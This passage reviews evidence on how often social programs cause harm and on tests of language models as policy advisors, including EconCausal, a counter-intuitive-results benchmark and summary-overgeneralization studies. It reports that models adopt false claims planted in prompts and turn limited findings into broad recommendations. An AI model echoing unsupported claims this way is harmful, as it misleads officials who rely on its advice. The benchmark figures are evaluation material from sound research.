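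Both counts leave out some kinds of harm. In its reply, *How do we make EEF trials as informative as possible?*, the Education Endowment Foundation points out that Lortie-Forgues and Inglis recorded only the main attainment result, so a program that raised reading scores but made behavior worse would count as a success. Short follow-up can also miss harm that appears later. Evaluations of crime programs commonly follow people for only 6 or 12 months, and a trial of Tennessee's pre-K that stopped at kindergarten entry would have been recorded as showing a benefit.

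### Medical reversals are a different count

People who argue that experts are often wrong like to cite medicine, where the numbers look much worse. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* lists 396 "medical reversals" among 3,017 trials, or 13%. The 13% figure understates the rate in one respect, because 1,373 of the trials tested new practices, which by definition could not be reversals. Among the 1,644 trials of practices doctors already used, the share is 24%.

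Neither figure is a rate of harm. The reviewers call a practice a medical reversal if a trial finds it no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care, so the list is mostly what a social scientist would call null results. One example is the cancer drug bevacizumab (Avastin), which cost $88,000 a year per patient. US regulators approved it for advanced breast cancer in 2008 and withdrew the approval in 2011, after further trials found that it did not lengthen patients' lives overall. Another example comes closer to harm, a trial in which people with wearable activity trackers lost significantly less weight than people without them.

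The 24% also depends on which practices researchers chose to test. They have most reason to test an established treatment when somebody doubts it, and three leading journals have most reason to publish the trial when the result is surprising. In social policy too, wide use by professionals is weak evidence of benefit. But an advisor would be wrong to quote 13% or 24% as the chance that a social program does harm, because neither figure measures that.

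### Why the counts are uncertain

Chance produces some of the harmful results. With the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, a program that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit on any one outcome and a 2.5% chance of showing significant harm. If none of the 141 education programs had any effect, about 3.5 of them would still show significant harm, and 4 did. If none of the programs in the crime reviews had any effect, about 16 of the 645 results would falsely show harm, compared with the 22 that did show harm. Sixteen is an upper limit, because programs that truly help rarely look harmful by chance. If only the programs behind the 413 results that were not significantly good had no effect, the expected number would be about 10. So chance could account for roughly half to three-quarters of the harmful results in the crime reviews, and for most or all of those among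 the education programs.

As with subgroups, the risk of a false finding of harm grows with the number of comparisons. A program with no effect on ten independent outcomes has a 22% chance of showing at least one statistically significant harm, so an advisor should ask whether the harmful outcome was the one the researchers named beforehand.

Small trials can also hide real harm. The 95% intervals in the education trials were 0.30 SD wide on average, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.077 SD. If a program truly lowered scores by 0.10 SD, a loss bigger than the average gain, such a trial would find a significant effect only about one time in four. Otherwise, the result would be null. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis also calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much more likely the data are under one hypothesis than under another, and judged 40% of the trials uninformative. But they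 compared "no effect" only with "some benefit", so their calculation can't distinguish a program that does nothing from one that does slight harm.

A search limited to journals can also miss most of the evidence of harm. Of the 22 studies in the crime reviews that found harm, 15 were dissertations or government reports that no journal had published. Selective publication can distort a whole field, as it has in research on nudges, which are small changes in how officials present a choice. Collins, in *Generalisability*, describes how DellaVigna and Linos compared nudges in academic journals with 126 trials run by two US "nudge units". The journal nudges raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points on average, compared with 1.4 for the nudge units' trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, which low statistical power made worse.

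These errors do not exactly offset each other. The education count is not affected by selective publication, but it includes many small trials. The crime reviews included searches for unpublished studies, but these could not find studies that nobody wrote up. A language model trained mostly on journals and press coverage of them has worse evidence than either, because its training data contains too few null or harmful results.

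### A good average with losses in some places

Even with a perfect count of past results, we could not be sure what a program would do in a new place. Suppose a job-training program changes people's earnings by +0.30, +0.20, +0.10, 0 and −0.10 SD in five cities. The average is +0.10 SD, but the program does harm in one city. Statisticians measure the spread of true effects with the between-study variance, τ² (tau squared). Its square root, τ, is on the same scale as the effects and is about 0.14 SD here.

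If effects in other cities follow a bell curve with that average and spread, the program will do harm in about 24% of those cities. More trials would not reduce this share. With enough trials, researchers might be 95% confident that the average lies between 0.08 and 0.12, but the effect in a new city would still have a 95% range of −0.17 to 0.37. An official who reads only that the program "works on average (p < 0.001)" learns almost nothing about how often it does harm.

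Researchers can't observe the true effects, so they have to estimate τ² by subtraction. Trial results differ partly because the true effects differ and partly because each trial has sampling error. If the estimates from many cities have an SD of 0.17, and each has a standard error of 0.10, then τ² is 0.17² − 0.10², or 0.019, which again gives a τ of about 0.14. Researchers can't do this with a single trial because they have only one estimate. Vivalt found that variation within one study is only a rough guide to variation between studies, so even after a large first trial, it is uncertain how well the result will apply elsewhere.

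Vivalt (2020), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, measured how much results vary in real programs, using studies of 20 types of program in developing countries, from deworming to small business loans. According to Collins, the collection held 635 papers and 15,024 estimates. When Vivalt used the result of one study to predict another of the same program and outcome, she got the direction right 61% of the time in the median case, compared with 50% for a coin flip. The typical error in size was 249%.

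Predictability varies widely between programs. In slides for a 2019 talk, when the median stood at 67%, Vivalt reported that the direction was predictable at least 90% of the time for only a few pairs of program and outcome: bed nets (malaria), payments to families on condition that their children attend school (enrollment), and text-message reminders (attendance). For microfinance and lessons in financial literacy, the figure was only slightly above 50% for most outcomes. The predicted direction was right 98% of the time for pairs with a large average effect and a small τ², compared with 53% for pairs with a small average effect and a large τ². Sampling error explained just 9% of the variation in results, so bigger trials would not have removed most of it.

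Many of these effects are close to zero, so getting the direction wrong does not necessarily mean that a program does harm. *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?*, a forum post with the same title as the paper, gives more useful figures from an early draft. After a significant positive result, the next study of the same kind was insignificant 61% of the time, significantly positive about 32% and significantly negative 7%. A program that succeeded in one place could therefore still do harm in the next, though an insignificant result was almost nine times as likely as a significantly negative one.

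Some of the variation is predictable. Government-run programs had smaller effects than programs run by academics or charities, even among studies of similar size. In the 2019 slides the difference was 0.05 to 0.06 SD. That is as large as the average effect in the education trials, so a government that copies a charity's modestly successful program could see no effect. But the comparison is between different programs, and governments may take on harder cases. Vivalt found that accounting for such characteristics reduces the unexplained variation appreciably, but most of it remains. In recent work with the same data, she predicted each study's result from a weighted average of all the other studies of the same program and outcome. The median error was 0.093 SD and the mean error 0.170 SD, which is large given that the effects are often below 0.10 SD.

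### Taking a result from one country to another

Official guides to evidence usually rank studies by method. A randomized trial ranks first wherever it took place, far above a non-randomized comparison of people who joined a program with people who did not. Pritchett and Sandefur (2013), in *Context Matters for Size*, argue that this ranking does not hold when an official in one country uses a result from another.

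Pritchett and Sandefur's main example is class size. In Tennessee's Project STAR, a randomized trial of the 1980s, ten more pupils in a class lowered third-grade scores by the equivalent of 0.27 SD. A careful study in Israel found a similar loss in fifth grade, and two economists relied on it when they put smaller classes on a list of proven programs for the World Bank to fund around the world. But in a Kenyan experiment, ten fewer pupils raised scores by only 0.04 to 0.06 SD. In an Indian experiment, larger classes had slightly higher scores, a difference that chance could explain. A study in Bangladesh that copied the Israeli method found that ten more pupils raised scores by 3.5 SD, which is too large to believe, and Pritchett and Sandefur give reasons to doubt it. There is therefore good evidence that the benefit of small classes differs in size between countries, but poor evidence that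 it changes direction.

The logical part of Pritchett and Sandefur's argument does not depend on class size. A simple comparison of participants with nonparticipants gives the true effect plus a bias, because people who choose to take part differ from those who don't. If such comparisons give very different results in different countries, anyone who applies one trial's result everywhere has to assume that the effect is the same in every country and only the bias varies. They see no reason to believe that. In Colombia, private-school pupils scored 0.22 SD higher than public-school pupils, while in Tanzania they scored 0.14 SD lower. After researchers adjusted for which families used private schools, the private-school advantage was 0.42 SD in Colombia and 0.75 SD in Tanzania. The bias differed between the two countries, and the effect seems to have differed too.

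An official therefore has to choose between a good trial from somewhere else and a weaker comparison using local data. With the τ of 0.14 SD from the job-training example, a perfect trial in one city will typically miss the effect in another by √2 × 0.14, or about 0.20 SD. A local comparison with a bias of 0.15 SD would come closer. Pritchett and Sandefur (2015), in *Learning from Experiments When Context Matters*, tested this with data on small loans, migration and education. The local comparisons had a lower mean squared error (the average of the squared misses) than experiments from elsewhere. Pritchett (2023) studies the same question in larger samples, covering 42 countries for the effect of migration on wages and 29 for the effect of private schooling on learning.

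Pritchett and Sandefur's result is a serious objection to advisors that rank evidence by method and ignore where it was gathered. It is less helpful for foreseeing harm, because mean squared error measures how far off an estimate is, and a method can do well on it while missing the few cases in which the effect is negative. Local comparisons also tend to make a program look better than it is, as those of pre-K may have done. For Scared Straight, the local evidence was a film about teenagers who had stayed out of trouble, and a small trial from another state gave the better warning. Pritchett and Sandefur want far more trials, run inside the organizations that deliver the programs, with fewer claims that the results apply elsewhere.

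An advisor can use both kinds of evidence if it remembers that they have different weaknesses. A trial that found harm elsewhere is a reason to look for the same mechanism locally, and a favorable local comparison is not enough to dismiss the trial's finding. When both kinds of evidence agree, the official has better grounds for a decision than either gives alone.

### When trials of one kind of program disagree

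This problem can arise quickly with a new type of program. Suppose a school district is considering buying an AI tutor, a chatbot that coaches students, and its advisor finds three randomized trials. In the first, teachers lead the sessions and math scores rise by 0.20 SD. In the second, schools only give students access, few students use the tutor, and scores hardly change. In the third, a university adds a tutor to some sections of a course, and final grades in those sections fall by 0.20 SD.

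These trials have little in common except that each tested something called an "AI tutor", so it would be misleading to treat them as a benefit, a null result and a harm from one program and average them to zero. The second is weak evidence about what a tutor does for students who use it, but good evidence about what happens when a school merely provides one. Math scores and final grades are also different outcomes, since instructors decide grades, which may reflect coursework and deadlines as well as knowledge. If some students at the university were already using other chatbots, the third trial compared one kind of AI help with another.

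Three trials that differ in this many ways can't show which difference matters. The advisor could fairly tell the district that effects have appeared in both directions, that teacher-led use has the better result so far, and that a lottery among the district's own schools would be more informative than any of the three trials. It would serve the district badly by reporting either that AI tutors "raise scores" or that they "lower grades".

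### A range for the base rate

The education trials allow a rough estimate of how many programs truly do harm, not just how many show statistically significant harm. The precision-weighted average effect was 0.04 SD. The spread that Lortie-Forgues and Inglis report, after allowing for sampling error, implies that true effects have a standard deviation (τ) of roughly 0.06 SD. If true effects are normally distributed with those values, about 25% of the programs have a true effect below zero. Most of these losses are too small for anyone to notice. About 7% of the programs lower attainment by more than 0.05 SD, and about 1% by more than 0.10 SD. These figures probably overstate the losses somewhat, because a few very large gains widen the estimated distribution.

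The same reasoning helps interpret a single trial that finds harm. *A Statistical Case for Qualified Scientific Optimism* (van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek, 2026) analyzed about 180,000 studies from 16 collections to estimate how often a significant result has the right direction. For education, it estimated 97% for all significant results and 88% for those that only just reach significance. Its model treats positive and negative results alike, but in education helpful programs outnumber harmful ones. With the average of 0.04 SD, the τ of 0.06 SD and a trial of average precision, a result that is only just significant has the right direction about 96% of the time if it shows a benefit, but only about 75% of the time if it shows harm. An official should take such a finding of harm seriously but expect it to be wrong about one time in four.

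For a new program that experts consider promising, 3% to 10% is a defensible starting estimate of the chance of harm, meaning a loss on the main outcome large enough to matter. The low end is close to the rate of significant harm in the crime and education counts. The high end allows for harm that small trials miss and for the 7% rate of significant reversals that Vivalt found among studies following a success. The range is based mostly on programs that someone thought worth evaluating and on outcomes within a year or two. It should be higher for types of programs with a record of harm, such as boot camps, and it is weak evidence about effects that take a decade to appear.

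The corresponding figure for a null result is 60% to 75%. Paying for a program that makes no detectable difference costs money and may displace a better program, and it is the most common mistake an advisor can help officials avoid. Harmful programs are at least six times rarer, which also makes them harder to learn about from examples. Among 100 past programs, only 3 to 10 would be harmful, and the trials would have identified only some of them.

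## Tests of AI on published studies

Researchers can test an AI policy advisor cheaply by asking it about studies whose results they already know. They give the model a short description of a program, an outcome and a setting, then compare the direction of effect it predicts with the published result. In the largest of these tests, the best models are right about 84% of the time. Most models do much worse when a finding differs from that of a similar study. They do worse still when the program had no detectable effect, which is the most common result in trials of social programs.

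### A benchmark of economics findings

Lee and colleagues built EconCausal from working papers that the US National Bureau of Economic Research issued between 1991 and 2025 and that later appeared in one of eight leading economics and finance journals. A language model read each paper three times and listed the effects it reported, and three other models scored the entries for accuracy. A strict filter left 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers. Three economics professors reviewed a sample of 206 entries and approved 87% of those that had passed the filter. They rarely objected to the direction of the effect, so most of the answer key is probably correct.

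For each finding, the model reads up to 100 words about the time, place and people involved, then labels the finding positive, negative, null or mixed.

In the simplest task, which has 1,807 questions, the model is given only the setting, the treatment and the outcome. The 19 models averaged 69% on economics and 67% on finance, and the best scores were 84% and 83%. A simple statistical program based only on which words appeared scored 47%, so the models rely on more than the presence of words like "subsidy" or "tax".

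A harder task, with 415 questions, also gives the model a finding from a related study. For example, the model is told that a higher subsidy raised insurance take-up in an experiment in Jiangxi, China, and is asked what a subsidy did in Massachusetts's health insurance exchange. Officials face a similar task when they use evidence from one place to make a decision in another. Lee and colleagues then repeated these questions with a false label on the example, without telling the models.

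### When a similar study found something else

With a correctly labeled example, the models were right 74.75% of the time on average. Copying the example's label would have been right 70.1% of the time, because that is how often the two studies in a pair had the same label. On the 124 pairs with different labels, the models averaged only 44.27%.

The example itself caused some of the errors on the mismatched pairs. When Lee and colleagues asked the same questions without it, accuracy on those pairs was 55.81%, so seeing the related study lowered accuracy by 11.54 points. For the 50 pairs in which one effect was positive and the other negative, the drop was 17.26 points. On the matching pairs, the example raised accuracy from 83.32% to 87.74%. Overall accuracy hardly changed. An official who shows a model a related study may therefore get answers that are no more accurate on average, with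 more of the errors in places where the program works differently than it did in that study.

Any extra text can distract a model. To check for this, Lee and colleagues replaced the related study with an unrelated one, which lowered scores by about 4 points on both matching and mismatched pairs. Distraction therefore explains only part of the 11.54 points. In a review of the explanations that five models gave for their wrong answers, the most common fault was applying the example's finding to the new setting without qualification.

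A mismatch doesn't always mean the setting changed the effect. In 74 of the 124 pairs, at least one study had a null or mixed result, and two studies of the same effect can get different labels just because one had more participants. The pairs are also only roughly comparable. A language model decided which ones to include, and three economists agreed with 8 of the 10 decisions they checked. Even a careful reader may be unable to answer some of the mismatched questions from 100 words.

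The same three economists each answered ten questions per task. With a correctly labeled example, they got 70.0% right, compared with an average of 68.9% for the commercial models on the same questions. The economists did better than the models on mismatched pairs (47.2% against 36.3%), but worse when the example had a false label (23.3% against 50.3%) and on economics questions without an example (35.6% against 55.8%). Thirty answers per task are too few to rank people against models, and two of the three economists had helped to create the benchmark. Still, given the low scores, the questions seem to be hard for specialists too.

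The models differ from each other far more than the average model differs from the economists:

| Model | All pairs | Pairs with different labels | Example with a false label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.6% | 80.6% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.3% | 66.1% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.5% | 39.5% | 70.8% |
| GPT-4o | 64.6% | 33.9% | 40.4% |
| Copying the example | 70.1% | 0% | 10.0% |

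Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.6% on the mismatched pairs, with a 95% interval of 73% to 88%, well above the next best model, so language models are not bound to fail on such cases. The average of 44.27% is a poor guide to any model an official would use, because it includes very small models such as Llama 3.2 1B. A buyer who looked only at the first column would be misled, since Llama 3.3 70B is slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 across all pairs combined but far behind it on the mismatched ones.

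Giving a model more time to reason does not reliably improve its answers. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-5 models improved when reasoning effort was raised from minimal to low, but did not consistently improve with further increases. When the example had a false label, more reasoning lowered accuracy by an average of 9.7 points across the GPT and Claude models tested, because the models agreed with the false label more often.

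### Programs that make no detectable difference

Across the EconCausal tasks, the models correctly identified 77.58% of the positive effects and 64.02% of the negative ones, but only 19.16% of the null results. Random guessing among the four labels would have been right 25% of the time.

Recognizing null results matters more for social programs than in EconCausal, which contains few of them. On the 141 education trials that Lortie-Forgues and Inglis reviewed, a model that recognized each kind of result as often as models did on EconCausal would score about 34%. Always answering "no significant effect" would score about 74%.

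The models' errors are partly due to the test, because a short description may not give the number of participants. If a small trial missed a program's small benefit, a model that answers "positive" gets no credit for a sensible forecast. Asking for the size of the effect would be fairer, because a forecast of 0.02 SD is nearly right when the true effect is zero.

But there are also signs of overconfidence. Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an older model, about the effect of a treatment on an outcome without describing the setting, and allowed "unknown" as an answer. It chose "unknown" for only 7% of the economics questions and 9% of the finance questions. On null results in finance, its confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 84 percentage points. An advisor this overconfident would describe many ineffective programs as beneficial and some as harmful.

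None of these figures measures how well a model recognizes harm. In EconCausal, an effect is negative if it lowers the outcome, so a program that increases crime has a positive effect. To test whether a model can foresee harm, researchers would have to mark each effect as good or bad for the people concerned and weight the rare bad ones enough to affect the score.

### Results that contradict common sense

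Scared Straight spread because it sounded right, so a test of an AI advisor should include results that surprised people. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (Yanjie He, 2026) classifies the results of 40 well-known policy evaluations as obvious, ambiguous or counter-intuitive to an informed layperson. Scared Straight is one of the 21 counter-intuitive cases. Another comes from Israeli daycare centers, where more parents came late after the centers introduced a fine for lateness, possibly because the fine made lateness feel like something they could pay for.

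Four models answered each question ten times under each of five prompts, for 8,000 trials in total. One prompt contained only the question. The others also told the model that it was an experienced econometrician, asked it to think step by step, gave it a template for its reasoning, or mentioned analysts who thought the policy had no effect.

The main finding is that step-by-step reasoning helped more with obvious cases than with counter-intuitive ones. On questions that asked for a direction, it raised accuracy by 26.7 points for obvious cases and 13.8 points for counter-intuitive ones. In the full statistical analysis, it multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 17.3 for obvious cases and by about 4.8 for counter-intuitive ones. The paper's explanation is that a model's first intuition also shapes the reasoning that follows, so longer reasoning only partly corrects it.

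Counter-intuitive results were harder for the models when they reasoned carefully, as an official should want an advisor to do, but not in general. With step-by-step reasoning, accuracy on direction questions was 83.8% for counter-intuitive cases and, working back from the published averages, about 97% for the rest. With the econometrician prompt, it was 64.7% for counter-intuitive cases and only about 48% for the rest. The table of raw results shows similar averages across all five prompts, 69% for counter-intuitive cases and 68.2% for obvious ones, but these combine prompts that had opposite effects.

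Even this narrower finding depends on very few cases, because only 8 of the 21 counter-intuitive cases require the models to give a direction. The other 13 are yes-or-no questions, and the models had little room to improve on these because they already answered that format correctly 98.7% of the time. The statistical model allows some cases to be harder than others, but assumes that reasoning helps equally with every case of the same kind. Thousands of repeated answers therefore make the result look more certain than so few cases justify.

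The weakness does not affect every model. GPT-5.2 was right on 94.5% of the counter-intuitive direction questions and 94.3% of all the direction questions, while GPT-4.1 got only 43.2% of the counter-intuitive ones right. Which cases are counter-intuitive is debatable. The author assigned the labels, and three people with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine predicted the results as a check. Their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the "correct" answers are also disputed. The case with the lowest accuracy (38%) was about laws that let people carry concealed handguns, and researchers still disagree about whether those laws increase violent crime.

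The wording of the questions is another problem. The models had to predict how an outcome would have changed without the policy. For Scared Straight, the right answer is "decrease", because the visits increased offending. A model with the right information about the visits could easily get the double negative wrong and answer "increase". This might explain why the models missed nearly a third of the obvious cases, and why reasoning step by step helped so much. When the right answer was "increase", 72% of the wrong answers were "decrease", which could come from misinterpreting the question as easily as from wrong information about the policy.

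### Repeated errors and false claims

Asking a model the same question several times did little to reveal its mistakes. In He's test, taking the most common of the ten answers to each question raised accuracy on the counter-intuitive direction questions only from 69% to 71.9%.

*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 1,261 conclusions from 276 field experiments in leading economics journals. For each one, the model had to choose between the true conclusion, its reverse and a claim of no relationship. It was right 78% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Over 20 attempts at each conclusion, it was almost always right about 71% of them and almost always wrong about 18%. So if an official asks a model the same question five times and gets the same answer, that is only weak evidence that the answer is correct.

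It would help to know in advance which questions belong to the 18%. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, topic and tone together explain less than 2% of the variation in GPT-4o's accuracy when it reasons step by step, and even that could be due to chance. This gives little support to their suggestion that topics such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas are harder to predict.

A false claim in the prompt lowered accuracy more than repetition raised it. In one prompt in the 40-case test, the model was told that some analysts believed the policy had made no meaningful difference, and was asked whether it agreed. The prompt included no names or evidence. Accuracy on the direction questions fell from 72% with the plain question to 34%, close to guessing. On the counter-intuitive ones it fell from 70% to 41.6%. These figures are averages over four models, so they do not show whether the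 claim affected GPT-5.2 less than the others.

EconCausal's false labels had a similar effect, lowering average accuracy from 74.75% to 58.66%. When Lee and colleagues changed only the false label, the models changed their answers in 49% of cases. Officials often paste a briefing into a model and ask for an assessment. If a sentence in the briefing confidently misstates the evidence, the model may repeat it as its own conclusion. A simple precaution would be to ask the question first without the briefing and compare the two answers.

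Telling the models that they were expert econometricians lowered their accuracy on direction questions from 72% to 53%, mostly because they too often answered that there would be no significant change. EconCausal's standard prompt also addresses the model as an expert economist, but with that prompt the models missed most of the null results. The effect of calling a model an expert seems to depend on the rest of the prompt, so an official can't assume that it makes the advice more cautious or more accurate.

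### Do models favor government programs?

An advisor that expects government programs to work would tend to overlook the ones that do harm. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026), Lee, Yun and colleagues from the EconCausal team looked for this kind of bias using findings on which supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results. For example, one side expects employment to hold up after a rise in the minimum wage, and the other expects it to fall. Four language models that had not seen the true results judged what each side would expect and identified 1,056 contested findings. Two economists reviewed 126 of the classifications and accepted at least 93% of them.

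All 20 models in the test did worse on contested findings than on the others, by about 13 points on average. In 878 of the contested cases, the true result matched one side's expectation. The models were right 70.3% of the time when it matched the pro-intervention side and 59.8% when it matched the pro-market side. Seventeen of the models did better on pro-intervention results, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which had a gap of 12.8 points. The other three, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, did slightly better on pro-market results.

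Harder questions do not seem to explain the gap, which was still 9.5 points when the team compared only questions with similar topics and difficulty ratings. But the gap overstates the bias. The pro-intervention side was right in 57.7% of the 878 cases, so leaning that way is the better guess when a model is uncertain. A model that guessed at random, choosing "pro-intervention" 58% of the time, would be right in 58% of the cases where that side was correct and 42% of the others. This would produce a gap of 16 points, even though the model's answers would favor each side about as often as the evidence does.

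The direction of the errors is a better measure. Out of every 100 errors by the average commercial model, only about 2 more leaned toward intervention than toward the market. For open models, which anyone can download, the difference was about 7. Claude Opus 4.6 leaned the other way, with about 10 more errors toward the market than toward intervention. A small average bias can therefore hide larger ones in opposite directions, so an official would need to know the figure for the particular model.

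The bias may also be larger in social policy than elsewhere. The accuracy gap was 20.2 points for health care and 14.7 for welfare and redistribution, compared with 1.0 for trade. But these groups are small, with about 100 findings each on health care and welfare and 38 on trade, and the share of pro-intervention results may differ between them. Health care and welfare deserve a larger test because an AI policy advisor would do much of its work in those fields.

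Lee and colleagues also compared two Qwen models before and after the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The accuracy gap grew from 9.9 to 20.3 points in the smaller model and from 11.5 to 16.4 points in the larger one. Some of the lean therefore existed before this training, which then increased it. Showing the models a single example that fitted either side did not reliably correct the lean.

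### Remembering the answer

All these tests use published results, so contamination, or recall of results seen in training, may have raised the scores. Recall is useful when an official asks about Scared Straight, because a model that can recall the trials can give better advice than one that has to predict their results. But a new program has no published results to recall, so the scores may overstate how well a model would advise on it.

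EconCausal offers the best check for contamination. Lee and colleagues gave the models 68 of the questions and asked which paper each came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly named the title, an author and the journal for 77.9% of them, compared with 26.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 7.4% for GPT-5.2. Gemini also did best on mismatched pairs, but it was no more likely to answer correctly when it recognized the paper. With only 68 questions, however, a modest link between recognition and accuracy would be hard to detect.

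The models were also tested on 101 pairs in which the target paper came out after August 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 82.2%, while Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 79.3% to 84.2%. The average over all 19 models fell by only 2.6 points. With 101 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of roughly 8 points, and the new pairs may be easier or harder than the old ones. Memory probably helped Gemini, but it can't explain most of what the models got right. The published comparison covers all pairs together, so it doesn't show whether Gemini would still reach 80% on mismatched pairs it could not have seen.

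Chen and colleagues argue that memorization did not drive their result, because GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, did better on papers from 2024 than on earlier ones. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because economists usually circulate a paper for a year or more before a journal publishes it, and GPT-4o could have seen drafts of many of the 2024 papers.

*Leveraging LLMs for Predictive Insights in Food Policy and Behavioral Interventions* (Kaiser, Lohmann and colleagues, 2024), a small study, points the other way. After extra training on studies of ways to change what people eat, GPT-3.5 predicted the direction of effects correctly 79% of the time for other published studies, but only 55% of the time for 12 unpublished experiments. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 50%. Twelve experiments are too few to establish how large the drop is, and the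 model is now very old. A firmer answer requires results that became public only after a model's training data ended, like those Vivalt uses.

A study's fame may affect a model's accuracy even where memory of the particular paper does not. GPT-5.2 was right on 94.5% of the counter-intuitive direction questions in the 40-case test, but on only 47.6% of EconCausal's mismatched pairs. The tasks differ, since EconCausal has four possible answers and includes an example that points the wrong way. But the 40 cases are also famous, because the author chose studies that the models had probably seen. Within the 40 cases, accuracy had no clear connection with a study's citation count, but this is not good evidence that fame is irrelevant, because there were so few cases and hardly any were obscure.

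### Selected results and newer models

The tests draw on a selected group of studies, because leading journals prefer clear and important results and the 40-case test required an unambiguous finding. Officials are more likely to ask about small local programs with weak evaluations, which would rarely appear in any of these tests. The four labels also omit the size of the effect, so a model gets full credit for predicting a loss whether pupils fell behind by a day or by a year.

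The newest models in these tests are Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and their makers have since released stronger ones. Scores on EconCausal's mismatched pairs rose quickly between generations, from 33.9% (GPT-4o) to 47.6% (GPT-5.2) for OpenAI's models and from 58.1% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 80.6% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) for Google's. Current models may well do better. Because the questions are public, an agency can run them on the model it plans to use, although later models may have seen the answers in training.

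### What summaries leave out

A model can get the direction of an effect right and still mislead an official by describing the finding too broadly. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries with the scientific and medical texts they summarized. It checked whether the summaries dropped the limits on who a result applies to, turned a past result into a present-tense fact, or turned a finding into a recommendation. In one example, a trial found that a diabetes drug, at two specific doses, controlled young people's blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks but had no effect on their body mass index. The summary called the drug an effective and safe option for young people with the disease.

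Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds. ChatGPT-4o's summaries of the same abstracts contained one in 65 cases, and Llama 3.3 70B's did in 89. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70).

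Instructing the models not to introduce any inaccuracies made most of them worse. The number of broad summaries rose from 65 to 80 for ChatGPT-4o and from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek, but fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 broad summaries from a set of abstracts in which only 20 were broad, so the test may have been too small to confirm a difference. Making the models' output less random made broad summaries considerably less common.

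This measure is strict enough to count a change from "was associated with" to "is associated with" as a broader claim, although few readers would be misled by it. The study covered medicine and general science rather than social policy, and all the models in it date from early 2025 or before. In social policy, a model could still turn "Children offered a pre-K place in Tennessee scored lower in sixth-grade math" into "pre-K lowers math scores", leaving out the place, the age and the comparison with mostly home-based care. An official in another state would need those details to judge whether the finding applies there.

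People also interpret unquantified statements differently. "Children like sweets" could refer to some children, most of them or all of them. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) warn in *Generics in science communication* that such statements invite readers to overgeneralize, especially when scientists and the public interpret them differently. An official can reduce the risk by asking the advisor to state who took part in the study, where and when it took place, and what the comparison was, and then checking those details against the study.

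## Forecasts of trials before their results were known

To test whether a model can predict a trial's results rather than recall them, researchers have to ask about results that weren't yet public when the model's training data ended. In the largest test of this kind for economics trials, the newest model's predictions were much closer to the results than predicting no effect every time. But the test averaged the errors over all results, so it doesn't show whether the model would have predicted that a harmful program would do harm.

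### How well people forecast trials

Human forecasts are the natural comparison, because an official without a trial or an AI advisor would have to rely on them. The largest collection comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website run by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Eva Vivalt. Researchers post a study there before its results are out, and anyone can predict the results. Recording forecasts in advance also guards against hindsight. A researcher who has used the platform observes that people find it easy to say "we never thought that would work" after a disappointing result.

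In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analyzed all 100 projects posted from 2020 to 2024, which had received 53,298 forecasts. They had results for 66. Those 66 had received about 34,000 of the forecasts, according to *Forecasting the SSPP Research Results* (2025), a survey in which the two economists asked people to predict what the analysis would show.

Forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, but their average forecast still predicted well which effects would be larger. Suppose they predict effects of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 SD for three programs, and the trials find 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The forecasts are in the right order, and halving them would make them exact. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend reducing forecasts in this way, which is called shrinkage, and giving more weight to people who have been accurate before. But shrinkage does little to reveal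 harm. If the third program had lowered the outcome by 0.05 SD, the halved forecast would have been closer to the result but would still have predicted a benefit.

In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, Ahrenshop, Golden and colleagues (2023) asked 280 academics and policy researchers to predict the effects of a program in Pakistan in which provincial politicians sent recorded phone messages to their constituents. The calls had no detectable effect on what people thought of their politicians or government. The forecasters expected much larger effects, often more than five times what the trial found. They remained too optimistic even after learning that a pilot had found no effect, and those who considered themselves experts on the subject changed their forecasts the least.

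Expertise in a field did not make forecasts more accurate on the platform either. Academics did better than non-academics, though only "slightly" in the first version of the analysis. The gap can be much wider when the non-academics have no research background. *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy* (Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts of an education policy experiment by 127 professional economists and 6,200 German households, and the households were far less accurate. Familiarity with how trials usually turn out may help more than knowledge of the topic, although neither study tested that directly.

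More confident forecasters were less accurate. When announcing the results, Vivalt (2025) wrote that this differs from most earlier research and attributed it to a group of consistently overconfident forecasters. A paid panel, whose members answered most of the surveys, did well. An official who asks colleagues for forecasts therefore has reason to be wary of giving the most weight to whoever sounds most certain.

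Averaging several people's forecasts is safer than relying on one, because it cancels the mistakes that differ between people, though not the ones they share. Otis, an economist, collected 9,295 forecasts from 863 academics about seven large trials, on subjects from psychotherapy to COVID-19 vaccination. Individual academics picked the better of two policies only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

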